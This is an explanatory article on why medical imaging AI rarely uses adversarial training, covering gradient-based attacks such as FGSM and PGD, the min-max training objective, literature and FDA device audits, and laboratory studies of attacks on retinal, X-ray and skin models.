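# Why medical imaging AI seldom uses adversarial training

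## What adversarial training is and how medical imaging models are built

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. When training an image classifier, the developer slightly alters each image in whatever way most increases the model's error, and trains the model to classify the altered image correctly. Researchers developed the method on handwritten digits and small photographs in the 2010s, and it is now a standard defence. Many proposed defences have failed against stronger attacks, but a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient.

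Medical imaging AI models read X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, retinal photographs and microscope slides. Some classify images, for example as showing pneumonia or not. Others outline a tumour or an organ, which is called segmentation. Developers of these models seldom use adversarial training. Possible reasons include a shortage of labelled scans, lower accuracy on ordinary images, the extra computing required, regulation, and the lack of known attacks on hospitals.

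### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and every image they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one set of pictures, the image-recognition network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

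Random noise did far less harm than tailored changes. A network still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right when the noise was so heavy that people could barely read them. Tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. A model can therefore handle grainy scans well and still be easy to attack.

Any image can be turned into any other if the changes are large enough, so a claim about attacks needs a limit. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the image, usually per pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half of the brightness range can turn every picture uniformly grey, which no classifier could label. Budgets chosen for photographs also do not always suit scans. Dong,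 Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound images each have their own intensity distributions and channels, so the same ε can be a faint change in one kind of image and a noticeable one in another.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on images that a stated attack has altered within a stated budget. A robust accuracy figure means very little unless the attack and budget are reported with it. Even then it is only an upper limit, since a stronger attack may lower it.

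Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters, while in a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers or no access at all. NIST describes white-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case and black-box attacks as the more practical kind. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it, and use the altered image on the real target. This often works. Szegedy and colleagues found that some of their adversarial examples fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on entirely separate images.

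### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. In this example, a score above zero means "disease" and a score below zero means "healthy". The image has 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, with brightness from 0 to 1. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, and a scan from a sick patient scores 0.2.

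The attacker has a budget of 0.005 per pixel, a little more than one grey level out of 255. Wherever a weight is positive, the attacker darkens the pixel by 0.005, and wherever a weight is negative, the attacker brightens it by the same amount. Each pixel then lowers the score by about five millionths. Over the whole image that comes to

$$0.005 \times 0.001 \times 50{,}176 \approx 0.25$$

and the score falls from 0.2 to about −0.05. The classifier now calls the patient healthy. (Pixels that are already fully black or white cannot move further, so the true figure would be somewhat lower for a scan with a black background.)

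*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the formula behind this. The score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of pixels. The budget ε stays the same regardless of image size, but the shift grows with n. At 512 × 512 pixels and the same mean weight, the shift would be about 1.3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight in a model for 224 × 224 images had an absolute value of 0.001 and the attacker picked each pixel's direction by coin toss, the score would typically move by about 0.001, roughly 1/224 of the worst-case shift.

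Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above explains well how tiny changes add up to a large one, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

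### How an attacker finds the worst direction

In a deep network, the attacker cannot read off a weight for each pixel, so they use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is the number used in training to measure how wrong the model's answer is for an image with a known label. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

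Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the gradient, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. The attacker can ignore the gradient's size because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving a pixel by less than ε gains nothing. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

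For a linear classifier this single step is exactly the worst case. For a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a direction that was right at the original image may be wrong a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
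3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a pixel has ended up more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and t for the step number:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

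For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels and trained with seven steps of 2. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget. To check whether PGD misses points with much higher loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though the test doesn't prove it and they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

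### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In this formula, δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel may change by more than the budget ε. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that makes the loss L as large as possible. 𝔼 is the average over pairs of an image x and its label y from the data distribution 𝒟. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. For segmentation, the developer uses a loss that compares outlines and keeps the rest of the formula the same.

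In one training step on chest X-rays, for example, the developer draws a small batch of labeled scans and holds the model's parameters fixed while PGD produces an altered version of each scan. Each altered scan keeps its original label, such as pneumonia. The developer computes the loss on the altered scans, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and discards the altered scans. PGD then alters the next batch against the updated model. The method takes a lot of computation because PGD runs at every step.

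Adversarial training keeps an image's original label after perturbing it, which assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the diagnosis. This is reasonably safe when the perturbation budget, ε, is small and the object is large. But Dong and colleagues observe that the diagnostically important region of a medical image often covers only a few pixels. If ε were large enough to hide a faint lesion, the training set would contain a wrong label, so choosing ε is partly a clinical question.

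For the linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact answer. The attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the 0.25 computed above. Training therefore treats the scan that scored 0.2 as if it had scored −0.05, which is a misclassification. Training can correct this by raising the scores of sick patients or by shrinking the weights on pixels that contribute little. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to a standard penalty on large weights, except that the pressure can fade once the model classifies with a comfortable margin. They also warned that if a model does not yet fit its data well, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

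Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training of a small digit classifier, but their way of finding the examples was too slow for wide use. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical with the fast gradient sign method. They gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on altered ones, and the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then showed that, when large perturbations are allowed, a network trained on one-step examples learns those particular examples and has no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). They trained on PGD examples instead, which is what most later work means by adversarial training.

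Their CIFAR-10 network shows how much a robust accuracy depends on the attack:

| Images | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 87.3% |
| One-step gradient sign | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a copy with ordinary training | Black-box | 86.0% |

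The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the opposite on images of digits, where adversarial training reduced the error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The effect on clean accuracy evidently depends on the task and the strength of the training attack, though NIST still describes a loss as the usual outcome. Model size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

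### Ordinary augmentation

Developers of imaging models routinely flip, crop and rotate training scans or add noise to them, a practice called data augmentation. These changes imitate variation expected in use rather than attacks, and developers choose them without looking at the model's weaknesses. Adversarial changes hardly ever occur naturally, and the training procedure computes them from the current model.

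As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. Error under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, about the same as with no defence. When developers call a medical model robust because they trained it with heavy augmentation, it may well be robust to a tilted patient or a noisy detector, but that gives little reason to expect it to withstand an attack.

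### The other "adversarial training"

Medical papers often use "adversarial training" to mean something else, the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, in which two networks compete. A generator turns random numbers into artificial images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or artificial. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two apart and improving the generator's ability to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

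Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) is also a min-max problem, which helps explain why both methods are called adversarial. But the opponent in a GAN is a second network with its own parameters, there is no perturbation budget, and the result is usually a generator of realistic images. The objective does not reward correct diagnosis of scans that an attacker has altered.

Medical imaging papers have long used "adversarial training" in the GAN sense. *Adversarial Networks for the Detection of Aggressive Prostate Cancer* (2017) uses the term for training a network to outline tumours on MRI scans while a discriminator learns to tell its outlines from those of experts. The term has a similar meaning in *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, and in *Adversarial Neural Networks in Medical Imaging Advancements and Challenges in Semantic Segmentation*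 (2024).

Even a careful review can use "adversarial training" to mean both training a model to resist attack and training a GAN. Kazeminia, Baur and colleagues (2018) covered 77 papers in *GANs for Medical Image Analysis* and told readers to distinguish between adversarial attacks, adversarial training and GANs. But they then wrote that the value of adversarial training became apparent when Goodfellow's group used it in GANs, and called the GAN procedure an "adversarial training framework". Anyone who counts medical papers by searching for the phrase will include both kinds of training and overstate how often developers have trained a model to resist attack.

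### How a medical imaging model is made

Building a model starts with a collection of scans, usually from hospital archives. Dong and colleagues say that privacy rules, rare conditions and the cost of acquiring images keep these collections small, and that the collections tend to be unbalanced, with many healthy patients and few with the disease.

Experts then label the scans. For a classifier, a radiologist or pathologist may record a diagnosis for each image. For segmentation, someone has to trace the outline of each tumour or organ. Kazeminia and colleagues describe acquisition and labelling as tedious, slow and costly, though they note that unlabelled images are often easy to obtain. Adversarial training adds no labelling work, because each altered image keeps the label of the scan it came from.

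Developers with a small set of labelled scans seldom train a network from scratch. They take one that has already learned general visual features from a much larger collection, often of everyday photographs (pretraining), and continue training it on the labelled scans (fine-tuning). They could use adversarial training at either stage. When the pretrained network is public, an attacker may know which network a product was built from without having the product's final parameters. NIST calls attacks that rely on such partial knowledge gray-box attacks.

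The developer then validates the model on labelled scans held out from training and reports metrics such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Good validation includes scans from other hospitals, because models often do worse under distribution shift, when the images they are used on differ from those they were trained on. For example, MRI scanners from different manufacturers produce visibly different images, and laboratories stain tissue slides in different ways. All of these tests use unaltered scans, so they measure clean performance but not robust accuracy.

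Before selling the model as a medical device in the United States, the developer needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), commonly through a 510(k) clearance. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* defines a 510(k) as a submission showing that a new device is as safe and effective as, or "substantially equivalent" to, one already legally on the market, called its predicate. A developer who decides on adversarial training only after clearance is changing a cleared product, and has to deal with the rules on updates as well as the training itself.

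## How often adversarial training is used, from literature reviews and device records

No published review or device audit appears to have counted the medical imaging models that use adversarial training. Research papers and the default settings of popular training software are fairly good evidence that the number is small. Records of devices on sale provide little evidence either way, because manufacturers publish so little about how they train their models.

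### Papers about robustness

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a count of how often adversarial training is used. In March 2023, Balendran and colleagues searched PubMed, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science for papers on machine-learning models that help with medical decisions such as diagnosis and prognosis. From 6,920 unique records, they selected 274 papers that described some form of robustness, meaning that a model keeps working when something about its data or setting changes.

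They then divided the papers into 526 applications, each a combination of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and kind of robustness. A paper on attacks against models in three specialties therefore counts at least three times. Noise and other alterations of the input were the most common kind, with 142 applications (27%). Distribution shift accounted for 110 (21%) and adversarial attacks for 40 (just under 8%). Attacks are studied mostly with images, though, and they made up 22% of the 167 image-based applications.

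It would be a mistake to read that as 22% of medical imaging research. Every paper in the review already concerned robustness, and most imaging papers do not, so the share in the whole field must be lower. Suppose that one imaging paper in ten concerned robustness and that the other nine ignored attacks. The share would then be 2.2%. (The one in ten is only an illustration. Balendran and colleagues did not estimate it.)

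A study of adversarial attacks may also not involve adversarial training, because a researcher can attack an ordinary model and just report how badly it does. The supplement to the review lists each paper's specialty, model type, data type and kind of robustness, but not its training method. It tags 26 papers with adversarial attacks, 23 of them on images. Only one, a 2022 paper by Roh, has adversarial training in its title. Other titles suggest different work. One paper is about detecting attacks on medical images, another presents MedRDF, a framework that protects an existing model without retraining it, and several assess how vulnerable models are.

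A paper's title doesn't reliably show which methods it used, so some of the other 25 papers may well have included an experiment with adversarial training. Even if all 26 had used it, they would make up only 9.5% of a collection devoted to robustness. The share could be higher than 9.5%, because a few papers elsewhere in the collection could have used adversarial training for another purpose, such as coping with noise.

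At least four of the 274 titles use "adversarial" in the other sense, for GANs or related methods that the researchers applied to problems such as small data sets, wrong labels and differences between sites.

The review has gaps too. Balendran and colleagues searched mainly for words like "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and they acknowledge that searching for "vulnerability" or "resilience" might have turned up different papers. They excluded papers that only proposed a new attack, which lowers the count of attack research but probably not of adversarial training. They looked for classification and regression models, so the review mostly omits work on segmentation alone. It also omits models built since March 2023.

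Attack research in the review is concentrated in a few specialties. Pulmonology has 13 of the 40 attack applications, dermatology 7 and ophthalmology 6. Neurology has none, although it is the third-largest specialty in the review with 73 applications. Brain tumours are counted under neuro-oncology, which has one attack application. Public data probably explain part of this pattern. Balendran and colleagues attribute the large number of lung applications to public datasets such as ChestX-ray8, which contains 108,948 chest X-rays.

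### Papers about defences

If adversarial training were common anywhere in medical imaging, it should appear in papers about defending models. For *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning for Health Systems*, De Aguiar, Traina and Traina (2023) narrowed 1,330 search results for 2018 to 2022 to 40 papers: 17 on attacks, 14 on defences and 9 on privacy. They found adversarial training in 20% of the defence papers, compared with 26.7% for defences that use GANs and 13.3% for defences that work on an image's frequencies.

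Those percentages match three, four and two papers out of 15, not 14, so the 20% probably means three papers. De Aguiar and colleagues nevertheless list adversarial training among the trends in defence.

Three papers on adversarial training in five years is very few, but the count doesn't cover the whole field. The reviewers cut 204 candidates to 40 after reading the full texts, and they excluded preprints, where many machine-learning results first appear. The proportion is more useful than the count, and most researchers defending medical models in this sample seem to have chosen other methods. But two more papers on adversarial training would have raised its share to around 30%, so the proportion is only a rough estimate.

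*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes a similar pattern without giving numbers. According to its literature review, many studies apply established attacks to medical images to show the damage they cause, while some researchers propose new attacks or defences.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on radiological images, calls adversarial training one of the most widely adopted defences but gives no count of its use. Adversarial training could be common among developers who defend their models and still be rare overall, if very few developers do so. The paper also says that other defences, including attack-detecting networks and statistical analysis of features, have not yet been extensively evaluated in medical imaging.

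### Default settings in open software

The software that developers start from may be a better guide to everyday practice than papers, which record experiments. nnU-Net, a leading choice for segmentation, automatically configures and trains a network for whatever set of scans the developer supplies. *++nnU-Net* (2026), a paper on an extension of the software, describes nnU-Net's "tremendous impact" in medical machine learning.

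*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) describes the nnU-Net training recipe in detail, and the recipe includes no adversarial training. The loss is the sum of cross-entropy, which penalises wrong labels pixel by pixel, and Dice loss, which penalises poor overlap between the model's outline and the expert's. During training the software applies only ordinary augmentation. It rotates, rescales and mirrors the scans, adds Gaussian noise and blur, varies the brightness, contrast and gamma (a non-linear brightness adjustment), and simulates low resolution.

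nnU-Net measures properties of the training scans, such as their size, and applies fixed rules to choose suitable settings. The loss and augmentations are part of its standard recipe, which does not include adversarial training, so developers who want it have to add it themselves. This omission matters more than it would in a single model because nnU-Net is designed to leave developers with few decisions. Most users probably don't add adversarial training, though the published recipe can't show how many modify it.

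*++nnU-Net* adds another kind of augmentation, based on image registration (aligning one scan with another). Its stated purpose is to make up for small or biased data sets, not to resist attacks.

Some software has no fixed training procedure to check for adversarial training. *MONAI* (2022) presents an open-source toolkit intended for building many different medical deep learning applications. Developers assemble their own training procedures from its components. Even if a toolkit included an attack as a component, that would show only that adversarial training was available, and checking whether developers used it would require looking at their own code.

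nnU-Net is strong evidence about one popular way of doing segmentation. It says much less about classifiers, or about the large pretrained networks that many developers now fine-tune.

### Records of devices on sale

FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices authorized for marketing in the US. The software vendor IntuitionLabs counts 1,614 entries in the September 4, 2026 update, the most recent authorized on June 29. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a total of 1,430 devices at the end of 2025, including 1,094 in radiology, and 331 authorizations in 2025 alone.

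IntuitionLabs cites a slightly higher total of 1,451 for the end of 2025, and timing may explain the difference. If a device's decision summary is not yet public when the FDA collects its data, the agency adds the device to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* in a later update. The FDA finds devices by searching those summaries for AI-related terms and has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive, so even the number of AI devices on the US market is somewhat uncertain.

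The summaries are also the main way for people outside FDA to learn how a product works. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 devices from 2024, 125 of them in radiology. The researchers went through the summaries by hand and recorded each device's manufacturer, regulatory route, predicate, review time and performance figures, the type of algorithm where the summary gave one, and the age, sex and race of the patients in the test data. They also noted whether the summary mentioned cybersecurity or a predetermined change control plan, which covers later updates to the model, but they had no variable for adversarial training.

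Cybersecurity came up in 91 summaries (54.2%), but this is a poor indicator of adversarial training. The researchers recorded only whether the subject came up, and a cybersecurity statement may be about passwords, encryption or software updates. Such measures can keep an intruder away from the scans, but they do not change how the model responds to an altered scan.

The same summaries often omit more basic facts. Only 49 of the 168 devices (29.2%) had figures for both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A manufacturer that doesn't publish those figures is unlikely to describe how it trained its device.

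Other audits have looked more closely at what manufacturers disclose about their models. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, checked the summaries of 1,016 devices for any description of the AI. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, examined 98 radiology devices for detection, diagnosis and triage, searching product web pages and related publications as well as the summaries. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 healthcare AI products on their public documentation.

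| Audit | Products | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Loganathan and colleagues | 1,016 | 567 named machine learning, deep learning or convolutional networks; 291 used only basic AI terms; 158 gave no AI detail |
| Youssef and colleagues | 98 | 42 gave some account of how the developer established the correct answers; 1 gave access to training data; none gave the instructions for labelling images |
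| *A trustworthy AI reality-check* | 14 | 7 gave a summary of the method; 5 gave the locations of the training data; 3 described the labelling procedure |

Even the most informative group in the first audit doesn't show whether developers used adversarial training, because a "convolutional neural network" is a type of model that can be trained with or without adversarial examples. In the audit of 14 products, transparency scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, and the four products without scientific publications scored lowest.

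Many products have no publication, which is where developers would be most likely to describe a training method. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed papers for 13 of their 98 devices, none of which described in detail how the developers had labelled the training images. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites an earlier study in which 36 of 100 AI products with the European CE mark had peer-reviewed evidence on performance. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a much lower figure, 12 of 1,357, from a team that used linked searches of a trial registry and PubMed. These shares depend heavily on how the researchers searched and which products they included, so they don't measure the same thing.

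### What a missing mention can show

The full applications to FDA may well contain more than the public summaries. Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, notes that the agency releases summaries that leave out most of what companies submit. Loganathan and colleagues add that many manufacturers withhold details of their algorithms as intellectual property. A company could therefore have used adversarial training and told FDA about it without any public record.

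How much one could learn from silence depends on how often a company that used the method would say so. Take 100 products and suppose, purely for illustration, that a company using adversarial training mentions it in one summary out of 20. If 20 of the products used the method, the chance of finding no mention at all would be

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If only two products used it, the chance of finding no mention would be 0.95², or about 0.90. Finding nothing would therefore favour the lower number by a factor of about 2.5, which is weak evidence. It would be even weaker if companies mentioned the method less often. None of these audits reports having searched for adversarial training, so we can't treat them as searches that found nothing.

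Open software is easier to check than commercial products. nnU-Net's developers listed the augmentations they used, and a method missing from that list is very probably missing from the default training. The case that commercial products seldom use adversarial training depends on the assumption that companies train their models much as researchers do. That is plausible, since both face the same shortage of labelled scans and both usually report performance on unaltered images. But a company with a security team and a large private archive of scans could be an exception, and outsiders might not know.

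Asking developers would be more direct. *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (2022) describes an international survey of participants in 80 competitions held in 2021, covering their working environments, strategies and algorithms. The median response was 72%. Of the participants, 37% had used k-fold cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly holds out a different part of the training data for testing, and 50% had combined several models. The published summary of results has no figure for adversarial training. Researchers could similarly ask device manufacturers whether they used it, at which stage and with what perturbation budget, and keep the answers anonymous to protect trade secrets.

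## How medical imaging models fail under attack in the laboratory

How much a developer needs adversarial training depends partly on how badly an ordinary model fails under attack. Researchers have tested this since 2018 by attacking medical models trained in the usual way. With full access to a classifier, they have made it misclassify almost every image using changes too small to see. Without full access, attacks range from making the model fail completely to having almost no effect, depending mostly on how closely the attacker can imitate the target model.

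### The first demonstrations

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) believed their paper, *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, was the first on adversarial examples in medical image computing. They wanted a harder test of a model than accuracy on held-out scans, and security was secondary. They fine-tuned three networks to sort skin lesions into ten classes, using half of a library of 1,300 photographs. They trained three others to outline brain structures on MRI, using a dataset of 27 scans. They then tested each model with black-box attacks, using altered images made with separately trained networks.

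Averaged over three attack methods, accuracy on skin lesions fell from 71% to 64% for the network Inception-v3, from 81% to 63% for Inception-v4 and from 80% to 56% for the much smaller MobileNet. The attacks differed greatly in effect. The one-step gradient sign method cut MobileNet's accuracy to about 27%, while the other two left it at about 71%. One of those two, DeepFool, changes an image only just enough to fool the network used to compute the change, which probably explains why its images often failed to fool a different one.

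For the brain scans, Paschali and colleagues measured overlap with the expert's outline by the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1. U-Net and DenseNet both scored 0.86 on unaltered scans. Under attack, U-Net fell to 0.45 and DenseNet to 0.67. Random noise that changed the scans by a similar amount reduced U-Net's score to 0.76 and DenseNet's to 0.85. A third network, SegNet, dropped from 0.84 to 0.60 under noise and to 0.47 under attack, which suggests that much of its loss under attack came from a general sensitivity to noise. The paper reports a measure of visual similarity but no perturbation budget, so its results are hard to compare with later ones.

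In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues reported much larger effects. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, for three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified skin photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively. White-box PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.02 reduced all three to 0%, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%.

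The AUC also fell to 0, far worse than chance. The attack had pushed each score towards the wrong answer, so the model ranked every sick patient below every healthy one.

For a black-box test, Finlayson and colleagues computed the changes on a second, separately trained ResNet-50. Accuracy was 0.01% for retinal photographs, 15.1% for X-rays and 37.9% for skin images. They also tried adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that an attacker can paste onto any image without recomputing them. Patches made on the second network cut accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks. With control patches made from real images that the model had classified most confidently, accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%.

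They gave several technical reasons why medicine might be especially exposed. Hospitals take scans with standard positioning and exposure, so an attack does not have to work across different angles and lighting, as it would against a self-driving car. Most developers fine-tune one of a few public networks, which helps an attacker build a good substitute for the target model. Specialists often disagree about borderline scans, so a reviewer may not suspect tampering when the model gives an odd answer on one. They also argued that billing gives doctors and insurers a motive to cheat, though the cases of adversarial fraud they described were hypothetical.

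### Whether medical images are easier to attack

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the white-box attacks on the same three tasks, also with ResNet-50, and varied the budget. At ε = 1/255, or about one grey level, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for retinal photographs and X-rays and 0.43% for skin images. Even the one-step attack reduced accuracy to below 2% on the first two tasks, though only to 30% on skin images. Splitting the X-rays into more diagnoses made attacks easier. At a budget of 0.3/255, the one-step attack left 16% accuracy with two classes and 3% with four.

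Their two-class X-ray model was poor even before the attack. It had 94% accuracy but an AUC of only 0.61, and it probably got most of its accuracy by answering "no finding", the more common label. Finlayson and colleagues attacked a model with an AUC of 0.94 on essentially the same task and still reduced its AUC to 0, so the vulnerability isn't limited to weak models.

Ma and colleagues exaggerated the difference when they concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, and their comparison may not show any difference. They said natural images often need a budget above 8/255, but that figure is for targeted attacks, in which the attacker must obtain one particular wrong label out of many. Their own attacks counted any wrong label as a success.

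They offered two explanations. The first is that medical images can have fine biological texture over large areas, which gives the attacker many sensitive pixels to change. The second, which they considered more important, is that networks designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object are too complex for a simple medical question, which makes the loss rise very steeply around each image. They plotted the loss around a few examples and found much steeper slopes for medical images than for natural ones.

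The plots fit the second explanation but don't test it, which would require training networks of different sizes on the same scans. Paschali and colleagues had done roughly that, and their smallest network, MobileNet, lost the most accuracy. Their result doesn't refute the explanation, because they used black-box attacks and a small data set, but a developer who only switched to a smaller network would have little reason to feel safe.

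Ma and colleagues also found that the altered images were easy to detect. Simple classifiers trained on the diagnostic network's internal values separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.98 for every attack and task. On natural images, similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks. Medical detectors trained on one kind of attack recognised the others perfectly. The altered medical images are probably easy to detect because the changes spread over the whole image and shift the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant areas, which produces unusual internal values.

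A detector lets the diagnostic model stay as it is, but these results don't show that it can replace adversarial training, because the attacks were designed only to change the diagnosis. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it and the diagnostic model at once, and Ma and colleagues suggested that changes concentrated on the diseased area might be harder to detect.

### What the attacker has to know

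A company would normally keep its model's parameters private. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) therefore studied an attacker who designs the attack on a substitute model and cannot query the target. Earlier medical studies of such attacks had trained the substitute on the same images as the target. Bortsova and colleagues varied the training images, the network design and the use of ImageNet pretraining to see how much each affects the attack.

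Researchers used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small microscope images of lymph nodes, some containing breast cancer. They divided the development images for each task into two halves with no patients in common, and trained two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They attacked the models with the one-step gradient sign method and 20-step PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. As a control, they randomly rearranged the pixel values within each computed change. These shuffled changes lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes rather than their size.

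The table gives the AUC averaged over both attacks and both target designs. "From scratch" means without pretraining.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design and images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different design, same images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
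| Both from scratch, same design and images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from scratch, same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both from scratch, different design, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Attacks on the retinal and X-ray models were much stronger when the target and the substitute network used to create the attack were both pretrained on ImageNet, even if their designs differed. A pretrained retinal model still had an AUC of 0.80 under attacks from a substitute of the same design trained from scratch. Bortsova and colleagues think that networks that start from the same ImageNet features learn similar boundaries between sick and healthy, so an image that crosses one boundary tends to cross the other.

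On the lymph-node images, by contrast, attacks between pretrained models of the same design were weaker. Pretraining had not improved the lymph-node model's performance on unaltered images, but it had raised the retinal model's AUC by 0.08 and the X-ray model's by 0.03. Bortsova and colleagues infer that the more a network gains from pretraining, the more it keeps of what it learned there, and the more easily attacks transfer. This is plausible, but three data sets are limited evidence for a trend.

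Training the substitute model on other patients weakened the attack in all three tasks when its design matched the target's. Halving the number of those patients weakened the attack further for retinal photographs, raising the AUC from 0.56 to 0.75. The patients came from random halves of one collection, but a real attacker's scans would probably come from different hospitals and scanners, which could weaken the attack more.

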